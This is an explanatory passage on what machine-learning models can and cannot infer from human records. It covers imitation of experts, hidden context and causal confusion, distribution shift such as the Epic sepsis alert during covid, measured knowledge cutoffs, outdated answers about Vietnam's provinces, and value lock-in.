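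Another relies on people writing mostly about what they know. Imagine a lawyer who answers 90% of legal questions correctly but only 30% of questions about cryptography, and a cryptographer with the opposite scores. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, each would get 60%. If they write equally often about both subjects, a model that copies the mixture will also get 60%. But if each writes 90% of the texts in their own field, the model will be right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84% of the time, even at a temperature of 1. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues give the general condition as

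E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

Here r_a and r_b are how well each expert does on a given question, g_a and g_b are the shares of the text about that question that each expert writes, and E is the average over all questions. The model can beat both experts only if, on the whole, the better expert on a question also writes more about it. Meeting this condition is not always sufficient. It probably holds for much technical writing, but seems less likely to hold for subjects on which many people are confident and wrong.

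In both cases, the model knows only what someone already knew. The third way goes further because the model combines facts known to different people. One expert may know which company a woman works for, and another may know which country that company is based in, but neither could say which country her employer is based in. Abreu and colleagues argue that a model can learn to answer such questions when combining single facts is simpler than memorising each combined answer.

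Zhang and colleagues say that their chess result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. Voting can pick a good move only if someone in the data played it. A program that learns from its own games does not have this limit. Voting is still useful for tacit knowledge, because a group of practitioners may together be better than any one member without knowing it, and a model trained on data from all of them can show the combined skill.

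### Models trained on old text

Language models are trained on so much text that it is hard to know whether a model has inferred something or read it somewhere. One test is to train a model only on text from before a certain date and ask it about later discoveries. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested an ambitious version in which a model trained on text up to 1911 would have to discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Some of the evidence was already in print. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, and astronomers had known for half a century that Mercury's orbit differs slightly from what Newton's theory predicts.

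The largest model of this kind is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) presented in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on English text published before 1931. The training text contained 260 billion tokens from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. Talkie's output describes a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a time of steamships, railroads and penny novels.

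These answers are a weak test of inference. Training taught talkie to predict what people wrote before 1931, and many of those people did not expect another world war either. Much of what happened later also depended on events that had not yet taken place, so no one could have inferred it from the old documents. A scientific discovery whose evidence was already in print would be a much fairer test.

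Futurism reports in *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data Speaks Like the Most Old-Timey* that talkie could write one-line programs in a modern programming language in early tests. No such language existed in 1930, so talkie presumably relied on examples in the prompt. Its makers concede that it has "a long way to go before this capability is notable". It is still unknown whether such a model could make a scientific discovery.

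Keeping later knowledge out is also difficult. Talkie generated the claim that Roosevelt was president from 1933 to 1937, which nobody could have known in 1930, so its training data must have included some later text. A leak like this would ruin Hassabis's test, since a single misdated physics article could give the answer away. Fine-tuning may introduce more later knowledge. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the team's page for the model, explains that the team taught the chat version to follow instructions using examples from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias, but then used another language model to judge its answers. If the judge was modern, as seems likely, its preferences may have introduced later habits of thought.

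If talkie fails to rediscover something, the cause may also be its small size by current standards or a lack of training text. To help account for this, the team trained a second model on modern text, using the same design and amount of computation, for comparison. If this modern twin can't solve a problem even with the relevant theory in its training data, talkie's failure on that problem is weak evidence about its ability to infer.

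### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses and could predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet:

F = G m₁ m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also covers falling apples and tides, which Kepler's ellipses do not. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that learns to predict orbits would infer Newton's law by itself.

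A model was trained on the successive positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It then predicted planets' positions in solar systems it had not seen before with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect agreement with the true positions.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet. For our own solar system, they gave it the true force at 1% of the points and asked for the rest. A model that had already worked out the law of gravity should need very few examples, but its predictions were poor. They repeated the exercise with thousands of simulated solar systems and used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. On five different samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas for the model's predictions. One of them was

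F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

In this formula, the force doesn't depend on distance. The same procedure produced the correct law when the researchers applied it to a comparison model with direct access to the planets' masses, velocities and relative positions. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the orbit model relied on separate rules of thumb that don't carry over between tasks.

The researchers found something similar with the board game Othello. Models trained on the moves of many games nearly always suggested legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned one to draw the current board, it often got pieces wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. Training rewarded the model for predicting moves, and it learned as much about the board as that required.

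The orbit model had only 109 million parameters, about ten thousand times fewer than the largest language models, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study*. A larger model might have found the law, but small size alone doesn't seem to explain the failure. The same article reports that Vafa and colleagues also gave orbital data in prompts to three leading models of 2025, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These too predicted the orbits well and produced strange force laws. They had certainly read Newton's law many times, but failed to apply it to the data. However, giving a model data in a prompt does not directly test what a large model would learn from training on orbits.

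Liu and colleagues think the problem was how the data was encoded. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token. The model therefore began training with no information about which intervals were close together, and had to learn this from the data. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model had learned the spatial layout only roughly, which would make it very hard to discover a law that depends on distance.

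They therefore trained new models on the coordinates as ordinary numbers, adding small random errors to make the predictions more stable. These models predicted well but still did not learn Newton's law. A model given the last 100 positions represented the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9), so it had in effect learned Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses.

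Liu and colleagues then let a model see only the last two positions. Two points are not enough to fit an ellipse by following the curve, but they are enough to use Newton's laws. If a planet is at position x_t now and was at x_{t−1} one short time step Δt ago, its next position is roughly

x_{t+1} ≈ 2x_t − x_{t−1} + a Δt²

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's present motion in a straight line, so the model only has to work out a. Under this restriction, its internal activity matched the true force almost exactly, with an R² of about 0.999.

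This was an easier problem than the original one, though. In Liu's simulations the sun always had the same pull. In Vafa's its mass varied from one solar system to another, and working out how strongly an unknown sun pulls on a planet takes at least three positions, not two.

Liu's evidence is also of a different kind. The researchers found the force inside the model because they already knew Newton's law and looked for it. As Vafa and colleagues point out, finding a quantity in a model's internal activity does not establish that the model uses it, and Liu's model did not output a law. The models that saw 100 positions also predicted long stretches of an orbit more accurately than those that saw only two. Training for accurate prediction therefore did not favor Newton's explanation over Kepler's, even though the orbits contained enough information for both.

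## What happens when the record leaves out the circumstances of a decision?

The simulated orbits in the last example contained everything a model needed to work out the force on a planet. But records of human decisions often leave out the reasons for them. The hospital files, for example, did not mention that a patient lived alone. When a reason is missing, even a perfect learner can't recover it from the records.

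The economist Friedrich Hayek called this sort of knowledge "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place" in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). One of his examples is a shipper who earns a living by filling ships that would otherwise sail half empty. The shipper could easily tell someone which ship has room this week, but the fact matters only briefly and to few people. Thousands of other people each know different facts of this kind.

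Hayek was arguing against central economic planning. Planners work from statistics, which lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be what matters for a decision. He concluded that planners must leave such decisions to the "man on the spot". A model that learns from pooled records has a similar problem during training, but not necessarily when it is used, because someone can describe the local circumstances in the prompt.

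Hayek also thought that people can often manage with a summary of the circumstances. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without knowing whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. Similarly, a record may be good enough without the full context if something in it varies with that context.

### What a learner can get from an incomplete record

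Let s be the situation as recorded, u the hidden context and a the action the expert takes. The expert knows both s and u, and takes action a with probability p(a|s,u). A learner sees only s and a, so the most it can learn about the expert's behaviour is

p(a|s) = Σ_u p(u|s) p(a|s,u)

This is an average of what the expert does in each hidden circumstance, weighted by how common that circumstance is among cases that look like s.

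Suppose a doctor treats exactly the patients who look pale. Half of all patients are pale, but nobody records it. The files show that half the patients got treatment, and nothing in them distinguishes these patients from the rest. A model trained to copy the doctor's decisions from these files will treat a random half of its patients, and will match the doctor in 50% of cases (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5). A million more files would give it a more accurate estimate of the proportion of patients to treat, but wouldn't help it identify which ones.

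Always choosing the most common action made a chess model better than the players it learned from, because it filtered out their random mistakes. It helps much less here, because this doctor makes no random mistakes and the decisions depend on whether the patient is pale, which the learner can't see. If 60% of patients were pale, a learner that treated everyone would match the doctor 60% of the time, compared with 52% for one that treated a random 60% of patients, but it would also treat the 40% who did not need it.

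The learner does better if the files contain some trace of that fact. Say they include a blood test that comes back low for 90% of pale patients and 10% of the others. A learner that treats everyone with a low result will match the doctor 90% of the time without any information about pallor. How much a missing reason matters therefore depends on how much s reveals about u. (Matching the doctor is only as good as the doctor's judgement, and going by pallor may be a mistake.)

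### Learning the wrong reason

Sometimes the record includes the real reason for a decision, but the learner relies on something else that accompanies it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two models that learn to drive by copying a person. One gets images of the road and the dashboard, and the other gets the same images with the dashboard covered. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. A driver who is braking at one moment is usually still braking at the next, so the light predicts braking very well in the recordings, and the first model learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light comes on only after the model brakes, so the first model never starts braking. The second model drives better despite having less information, because it had to learn to brake for pedestrians.

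De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in simple control tasks and Atari video games by showing the learner the expert's previous move, for example as a small number in the corner of the screen. In the game Pong, the model given this number predicted the expert's moves in new recordings better than the model without it, but scored lower when it played. They also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic driving game. A model given the car's recent path predicted the demonstrated driving better than one without it, but had about twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38 on average, with a wide spread). Developers often judge models by how well they predict new recordings, and in both cases they would have chosen the worse model.

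Adding information to a record can therefore make a model less useful. If the hospital's files also showed when staff booked a bed for the night, a model might learn to recommend keeping patients who already had a bed booked, which would make it useless for deciding whether to book one.

De Haan's team trained a network that could work with any subset of its inputs, then searched for the subset that led to good decisions. In the control tasks, after a few dozen runs with different subsets, the network performed almost as well as a model without the misleading input. Asking the expert what to do in selected situations also helped in the control tasks but failed in the Atari games.

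Researchers are still working on this problem. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) tests another remedy on a simulated two-armed robot, with six irrelevant cubes in the training scenes as a distraction. Human feedback doesn't automatically solve the problem either. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study of three robot tasks in which models learned goals from people's comparisons of pairs of attempts. The models picked up on the wrong features even with many comparisons.

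### When a model treats its own choice as evidence

When a doctor decides to treat a patient they have seen, the decision is evidence that the patient was pale, but the same decision by a model that hasn't seen the patient is not. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues explain in *Shaking the foundations* (2021) why a model trained to predict sequences of actions and results can miss this difference.

Suppose one box holds a prize and another holds a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is opens the right box, and a model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside. When the model chooses for itself, it picks a box at random and finds the prize half the time. But once it has picked a box, it predicts a prize with certainty, because every box opened in the records held one.

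The model has used p(u|a), the probability that the prize is at location u given that an informed expert chose a. It should have used p(u|do(a)), where "do" means that the choice was made without knowledge of u. Such a choice gives no information about the prize's location, so p(u|do(a)) = p(u) = ½.

This mistake can grow as the model keeps choosing. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert in the records plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model tries machine 3 and wins nothing. This should count against machine 3, since a loss is three times as likely on a bad machine as on the best one. But the model also counts its own choice as evidence, and an expert would be six times as likely to choose machine 3 if it were the best. Together, the choice and the loss multiply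 the model's odds that machine 3 is the best rather than, say, machine 1 by 6 × ⅓ = 2. In two of the three reported runs, the model got stuck on a bad machine, and in one of these it played the same bad machine in 19 of 20 rounds. When the researchers stopped it from counting its own choices as evidence, it settled on the best machine in all three runs.

A chatbot could make the same mistake, because it predicts each word from text that includes its own earlier replies. If it guesses that a user is a nurse, it may later treat the guess as something the user said. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the user's own messages reveal the hidden context, and larger when they are ambiguous.

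More records of the same kind do not help, even if they include every possible sequence of choices and results. Ortega's team instead proposes letting the model act during training while an expert who knows the hidden context shows what it should have done at each step. The model can then learn that its own choices are not evidence about u. It would still find the prize only half the time, but it would no longer predict success with certainty.

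### Why observation often can't settle what an action would do

Predicting what would happen if someone acted differently is harder than copying an expert. Suppose the doctor's files cover 1,000 patients. Of the 500 who got the treatment, 100 died, and of the 500 who did not, 25 died. The treatment may have quadrupled the risk of death. Or the pale patients may have been so ill that 200 of them would have died without it, in which case it halved the number of deaths. Both explanations fit the files because the doctor treated every pale patient. No analysis of these files alone, including training a model on them, can determine which is right.

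Recording pallor would let a learner copy this doctor perfectly, but it would not answer this question, because there would still be no untreated pale patients to compare. Answering it would require records from doctors who treated similar patients differently, or from a trial that assigned the treatment at random.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl has argued from such cases that a system that only fits observed data can learn associations but can't reason about actions and experiments. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) quote this argument in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, but add that the observed data may include other people's experiments, from which a learner might pick up how to experiment.

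The researchers tested this with a simulated system of five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed from one episode to the next. In the training records, an expert first altered each variable in turn to see what else changed, then used the results to make a given variable as large as possible. The model learned only to predict the expert's actions. D never affected E in any training episode, even indirectly. They then let the model act in systems where D was the main influence on E. It experimented as the expert had, discovered the new link and used it to earn close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the optimal strategy more closely than they matched simpler strategies, such as relying on correlations.

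Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 2022 language model trained only to predict text. The model had to experiment with objects that differed in colour, shape and texture to find out which of these features mattered. Its prompt contained four worked examples in which, for instance, colour or shape mattered but texture never did. Chinchilla could then solve cases in which texture mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

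This doesn't refute Pearl's point about what observation can establish. The model learned from the records how to find out whether D affects E, but not the answer. It still had to experiment when tested, and the researchers' further experiments confirmed that observation alone was not enough. The systems were also small and had no feedback loops. Lampinen and colleagues expect models that learn by acting to be generally more reliable.

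The expert in this study starts out knowing as little as the learner, and the record includes everything the expert finds out. In the game with the boxes, the expert knows where the prize is from the start. This difference affects what people should record. A model can't learn to check for pallor from files that contain only a doctor's decisions, but it might from files that also contain the doctor's questions and examinations.

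### Supplying the missing context

Recording u works if people know which circumstances matter, but the builders of the TEA laser did not know that the length of the lead mattered. A model can also request missing information when it is used. In the pallor example, one question to a nurse would raise the model's agreement with the doctor from 50% to 100%, provided the model detected that something was missing. Querying an expert during training can correct a model that has learned the wrong reason for a decision, but it does not reveal whether the next patient is pale. Someone has to supply such facts when the model is used, or the model needs a way to look them up.

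Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) found that models did better on professional work when they had more context about the task. They tested the models on *GDPval*, a set of tasks that OpenAI built from the work of experienced professionals in 44 occupations.

*SkillsBench* (2026) tests whether written guides to a kind of task help AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). The first version, described in the survey *SoK* (2026), had 86 tasks from fields such as healthcare, finance and manufacturing, and curated guides raised the average success rate from 24.3% to 40.6%. In newer results with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, curated guides raised the success rate by 18.2 to 24.8 percentage points. When the agents wrote their own guides first, their success rate was 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no guide, partly because some of those guides stated errors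 as fact.

Automatic methods can also produce useful guides. *Skill∞* (2026) presents one that starts from a generic guide and improves it. On the same benchmark, an agent passed 60.7% of tests with the resulting guides, 56.4% with the human-curated ones and 45.5% with none. But these guides mostly provide know-how rather than facts about a particular case. In the pallor example, the model could learn from a guide to treat pale patients, but not which patients are pale.

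An organisation's internal context is closer to u. Yavin, Zadok and colleagues (2026), in *Organizational Context for the Enterprise Security Brain*, give an example from their work at the company Sola Security. Two online storage folders have identical settings, and a scanner flags both as open to the public. One holds images for a website, so the warning is irrelevant. The other holds payment data, and the right verdict depends on a document in which the company accepted the risk for a temporary arrangement with a supplier. The settings are s, and a model trained on settings alone could not separate the two cases, however much data it had.

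Yavin and colleagues gave an agent access to a company's live settings and to facts that a program had extracted from the company's policies and reports. In 29 of 30 cases, the agent noticed that a reported problem no longer matched the live settings. It scored 0.83 out of 1 at judging whether settings complied with company policy. But the researchers did not run the agent without the documents, so the results do not show how much the documents helped.

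Hua and Lian (2026), in *WorkWorlds*, made a more informative comparison. They rebuilt a pharmaceutical company from real, anonymised records and set eight tasks based on events at the company. Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol each did every task both with all the files that the relevant employee could see, which ran to hundreds, and with only the handful that an expert in the field had picked for the task (nine in a typical case). Hua and Lian scored the work against 72 requirements and checked whether the model had read the evidence needed for each one.

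| | All the employee's files | Files picked by an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements met | 68.0% | 76.7% |
| Necessary evidence read | 72.8% | 90.4% |
| Requirements met when the agent had read the evidence | 84.2% | 82.7% |
| Requirements met when it had not | 23% | 22% |

The agents did about equally well in both conditions once they had read the right files, so the experts helped mostly by knowing where to look. The gap between the last two rows probably overstates the value of the evidence, because requirements that are easy to meet may also have evidence that is easy to find. With only eight tasks from one company, the benefit of an expert's selection could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 16 points.

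In one task, defending a validation, the experts' selections lowered the agents' performance by 13 points, although the agents read the listed evidence just as often. Hua and Lian suggest the experts had left out related records that the agents needed to make sense of that evidence. If so, the experts relied on background they didn't think to include.

Both studies also cover only context that someone had written down. Hua and Lian had reviewers check that the employee's files contained enough evidence for every requirement, and filled the one gap they found. Yavin and colleagues used no support tickets or conversations, although they name both as places where companies keep such knowledge. If a fact was only mentioned over lunch, an agent can't find it in the files and would have to ask someone who was there.

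## How does a model go out of date when facts, language and norms change?

Even a fact recorded in a company's files may later stop being true. A model trained on those files then gives worse answers, although the model itself hasn't changed. Some changes in the world make this problem easier to notice and fix than others.

### Three kinds of shift

Let x be the input a model receives and y the right answer. Statisticians sort distribution shifts by which probabilities change.

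In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the relationship between inputs and correct answers, p(y|x), stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then used on cartoons. A cartoon cat should still be labelled a cat, although the training data contained no cartoons. The program's developers can detect the change without labelling any of the new pictures, because they look different from the old ones.

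In label shift, the mix of outcomes changes but each outcome looks the same as before, so p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays the same. Suppose a flu test comes back positive for 90% of patients with flu and 10% of patients without it. In a quiet month, 10% of patients have flu, 18% test positive, and only half of the positive results are correct. In an epidemic, 50% have flu, 50% test positive, and 90% of the positive results are correct. The clinic can work this out without examining anyone again. If a share s of patients test positive, the share who have flu is

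q = (s − 0.1) / 0.8

*Online Label Shift* (2023) presents a more general method, which uses an existing model's predictions to keep track of a changing mix.

In concept shift, the link between inputs and answers changes, as when a polite word becomes an insult. Both p(y|x) and p(x|y) change. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls this the hardest kind of shift for any system that learns from examples, because the change happens outside the learning procedure and no system can be robust to every possible concept shift. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) describes the worst case, in which the data from before and after the change are indistinguishable without the labels.

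### A phrase that turns hostile

A phrase might appear in 1,000 messages a day on a social network, 5% of them hostile. The network's filter lets the phrase through, which is sensible because blocking it would remove 950 harmless messages a day to catch 50 hostile ones. Then some users adopt the phrase as a coded insult, and the hostile share rises to 60%. The filter still lets it through and now misses 600 hostile messages a day. If the phrase is no more common than before and the messages look the same, the change won't be visible in the filter's inputs or decisions.

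People who know what the phrase now means could discover the change by reading a few messages. In a random sample of 20, they would expect to find one hostile message before the change and twelve after it. Even a million unlabelled messages would not reveal the change without fresh labels or information from another source. The case for human feedback is strongest here, but it depends on some assumptions.

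The argument assumes that the messages look the same in every respect the model can see. In practice, hostile uses may come from different accounts or appear next to different words, and a model that reads the whole conversation might pick this up. The argument also assumes that the reviewers understand the new meaning. People choose coded insults so that outsiders will miss them, and a reviewer from outside the group may label all 20 messages harmless. The reviewers must also see messages that the filter let through. If they only handle complaints about blocked messages, they will never come across the phrase. Finally, the argument assumes that nobody has explained the new meaning in writing. Once a newspaper has done so, a developer or a model with access to the article can read the explanation.

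Even correct labels would solve only part of the problem. Once the developers know that 60% of uses are hostile, the best single rule is to block the phrase, which removes 400 harmless messages a day. To do better, the filter would have to tell hostile uses from harmless ones. If that depends on who is speaking to whom, and the filter doesn't receive that information, the problem is again hidden context.

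### The sepsis alert that a hospital switched off

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and early treatment can save lives. Many American hospitals use a model from the software company Epic Systems that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the risk is high. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first covid patient, the University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off because nurses had reported that there were too many.

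*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) attributes the false alerts to a change in what fever indicated. The model had learned to treat fever as a sign of bacterial sepsis, but many of the new patients had a fever because of covid. On this account, the change was a concept shift.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted sepsis alerts at 24 hospitals, including Michigan's. Daily alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363, between the third week before each hospital's first covid case and the third week after it, although the number of patients fell 35%. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%.

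These counts fit more than one explanation. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which is covariate shift. There may also have been more sepsis, which would be label shift. Wong and colleagues did not check how many alerts were correct, so their figures can't separate these explanations from the one about fever. If covid was causing the extra alerts, a hospital that assumed label shift and applied a formula like the one for the flu test would have wrongly concluded that sepsis was spreading.

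Nurses raised the problem, but a program that counted alerts would also have detected a change. Judging whether the alerts were wrong was harder and required clinicians who knew the patients. The hospital stopped all the alerts, including any that were correct, and the clinicians' feedback didn't improve the model.

The model also had weaknesses unrelated to covid. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, it reportedly identified 87% of high-risk patients, but only 53% when researchers used only data from before staff ordered a blood culture. Much of its apparent skill therefore came from signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis. The driving model that learned to brake when the dashboard light was on made a similar mistake.

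Ordinary change does less damage than a pandemic. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* estimates how a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 would perform in 2017–2019. Among 100 patients, 11 of whom have sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than it did in 2008–2010.

### Where a model's knowledge ends

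Researchers can measure how a language model ages by testing how well it predicts new text. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained one model on text published up to September 2017 and another on the same amount of text that included articles from 2018 and 2019. They tested both on other articles from those two years. They measured perplexity, which is e^(L/T), where L is the training penalty summed over the test text and T is the number of words in that text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

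On the largest collection of news, the older model's perplexity was 21.3, 16% higher than the up-to-date model's 18.4, and the gap grew as the articles got newer. The older model's predictions worsened faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle topics. It did especially badly on words that had recently become common, such as "Novichok". In another news collection, its perplexity on such words was 110, compared with 22 for all words. A model with 60% more parameters made better predictions overall but went out of date just as quickly.

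Those models were tiny by current standards. For recent ones, the usual guide is the developer's announced knowledge cutoff. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) checked these dates using 200 multiple-choice questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, about financial facts that first became public that month. A model's accuracy is fairly steady for the months it knows about, then declines and settles at a lower level, often close to the 25% expected from guessing. The last column of the table gives the first month at the lower level.

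| Model | Released | Stated cutoff | Accuracy reaches lower level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | April 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | February 2025 | February 2025 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | none listed | April 2025 |

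Most of these dates agree to within a couple of months. GPT-5.6 Sol seems to contain information about some events after its stated cutoff, although its date could plausibly be as early as March. The Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B was about ten months out of date at release.

A model's knowledge can also run out gradually, which a single cutoff date doesn't show. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall in October 2025, eight months before it reached the lower level. One likely reason is that people go on writing about an event for years, so the training data contains less about the last months before a cutoff.

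*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) reports a much larger gap between the stated and measured cutoffs of Llama-3.3-70B. The developer states a cutoff of December 2023, but the model did no better than chance on questions about financial facts from after the second quarter of 2021. For GPT-5, the stated and measured dates matched.

Asking a model for its training cutoff is no more reliable than trusting the developer's stated date. *LLMLagBench* (2025) measured a cutoff of September 2023 for GPT-OSS-120B, a downloadable OpenAI model. OpenAI's stated cutoff was July 2024, and the model gave September 2021 when asked. It declined to answer only 32% of questions about events after the measured date. A user who relies on the model to decline when its knowledge is out of date will therefore often get a wrong answer.

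### New facts, old answers

A model can also learn that a fact has changed and still give the old answer. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34 and abolished its districts, which put most addresses out of date. Phan and Nguyen (2026) tested 67 models on this reform in *ViAdminShift*. They counted a model as knowing about the reform if it could name the new province for at least half of a sample of old wards (the smallest administrative units) when the question mentioned the 2025 reorganisation. At least 20 models passed.

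Phan and Nguyen then asked the same questions without mentioning the reorganisation. Fourteen of the 20 models gave only the new province in at most 11% of their answers. Most of the other answers gave the old province, sometimes with a note about the change. When the question began with "as of" and a recent month, six of the 20 gave only the new province every time.

These models had the new information, so their mistakes were not due to a gap in the training data. Phan and Nguyen did not examine that data, but they suggest that text about the old provinces may outnumber text about the new ones. If so, a model can be out of date even about changes that happened before its knowledge cutoff, because its training data includes decades of older text and much less about the recent change.

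The old answers may have been reasonable, because the questions named a district that no longer exists and so could be read as asking about the old map. Phan and Nguyen tested this by asking about wards under their new names, without any district. For names that had also existed before the reform, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 gave the old province alone at most 1% of the time, so the mention of the old district may well explain their earlier answers. DeepSeek's model still gave the old province 82% of the time.

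Many developers put today's date in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. With the date there, ten of the 12 models answering without step-by-step reasoning still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of their answers. Putting the date in the question itself worked better. When the models also reasoned step by step, it eliminated such answers in seven of the eight models tested. These follow-up tests used only 80 wards and ran once per model, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

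### Do models lock in old values?

The values reflected in a model's output can also go out of date. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that social movements deliberately change language to challenge prevailing views. The Me Too movement, for example, challenged behaviour towards women that many people had considered acceptable. A model trained on earlier text will reproduce the older, less inclusive views, and products built on it will help keep those views in circulation. Bender and colleagues call this risk "value-lock".

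They thought newer training data would only partly solve the problem. News organisations often ignore peaceful protests and concentrate on violent ones, so newer data may still omit or misrepresent a movement. They also doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain their models often enough.

Companies have since paid that cost. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, and both had some knowledge of events from earlier that year. But recent text is only a small part of their training data. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) points out that training data probably mix attitudes from many years. Older attitudes could therefore dominate a model's answers in the same way as Vietnam's old provinces.

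Social movements change what people write about the past. Bender and colleagues note that as Black Lives Matter grew, Wikipedia editors wrote and updated articles about earlier shootings and police violence. A model trained after such a movement also learns from the newer accounts of older events.

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) compared models' opinions with people's answers in successive waves of surveys, and found that the models' opinions were closest to those in the latest wave. This is evidence against value lock in its simplest form. The paper conjectures that the 
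reason may be that most of the human feedback used in fine-tuning comes from people who hold present-day opinions.

In *ChronoCulture*, Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can describe how opinions change. They took questions that two international surveys had asked in the same country in different years, which gave them 10,360 pairs from 72 countries. In 2010, for example, 46.5% of French respondents agreed or strongly agreed that people worry too much about the environment and not enough about prices and jobs. By 2020, 17.4% did. The researchers gave six models the country, the year and the question, and asked what percentage of people chose each answer.

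The models' predictions for the two years were usually too similar. Among pairs where opinion had moved at least moderately, both predictions were closer to the same year's results in 80% to 87% of cases, depending on the model, and each was closer to its own year's results in only 9% to 15%. The researchers had already excluded the quarter of question–country combinations that each model predicted worst, to make sure that the models didn't simply lack information about a country's views.

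The surveys ended in 2022, before the training cutoffs of the most recent models, so the cutoff alone cannot explain these errors. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts in Security* (2026) reports a similar result for a yearly survey of computer-security professionals. The models' simulated answers hardly varied between runs, but they did not follow the yearly changes in the real answers.

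These findings are compatible with the models being close to the latest survey wave, because a model may express fairly recent opinions and still describe them as if a country had always held them. Neither result covers norms that change after a model's training has ended, the case that worried Bender and colleagues most. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that researchers have worked extensively on updating models' facts but much less on updating their norms and values.

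### Retraining, search and retrieval

Retraining can correct a model for any of the three kinds of shift if the new data show the change. For covariate shift, the cat-and-dog program's developers can add labelled cartoons. Correcting for concept shift requires new labels, or new text that makes the change clear. A language model trained on recent conversations might learn that the phrase has become an insult if people reply to it angrily, but a filter retrained on old labels would keep letting it through.

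Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, and the model still goes out of date between rounds. Lazaridou and colleagues tried the cheaper method of updating a model on each new article as it appeared. Its perplexity on newly common words fell from 110 to 66, but it became worse at predicting older text. One aim of continual learning is to avoid this kind of loss.

Label shift may not require retraining. The clinic with the flu test only has to update its estimate of how common flu is. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* explains that a hospital can make a similar but broader adjustment to the second version of Epic's sepsis model by reweighting its predictors based on the hospital's own patients. Hospitals still need to check the model locally. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction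 Model* examined 227,091 hospital stays and found that this version's accuracy varied considerably between four health systems and that it still produced many false alarms.

When a fact changes, it is often easier to give the model a document than to retrain it. In retrieval, software finds relevant passages in a collection of documents and adds them to the prompt. Web search does the same with pages from the internet. Lazaridou and colleagues gave models news articles from 2009 and asked questions about them. A model trained on text up to the end of 2008 answered exactly as well as one trained on text up to the end of 2009.

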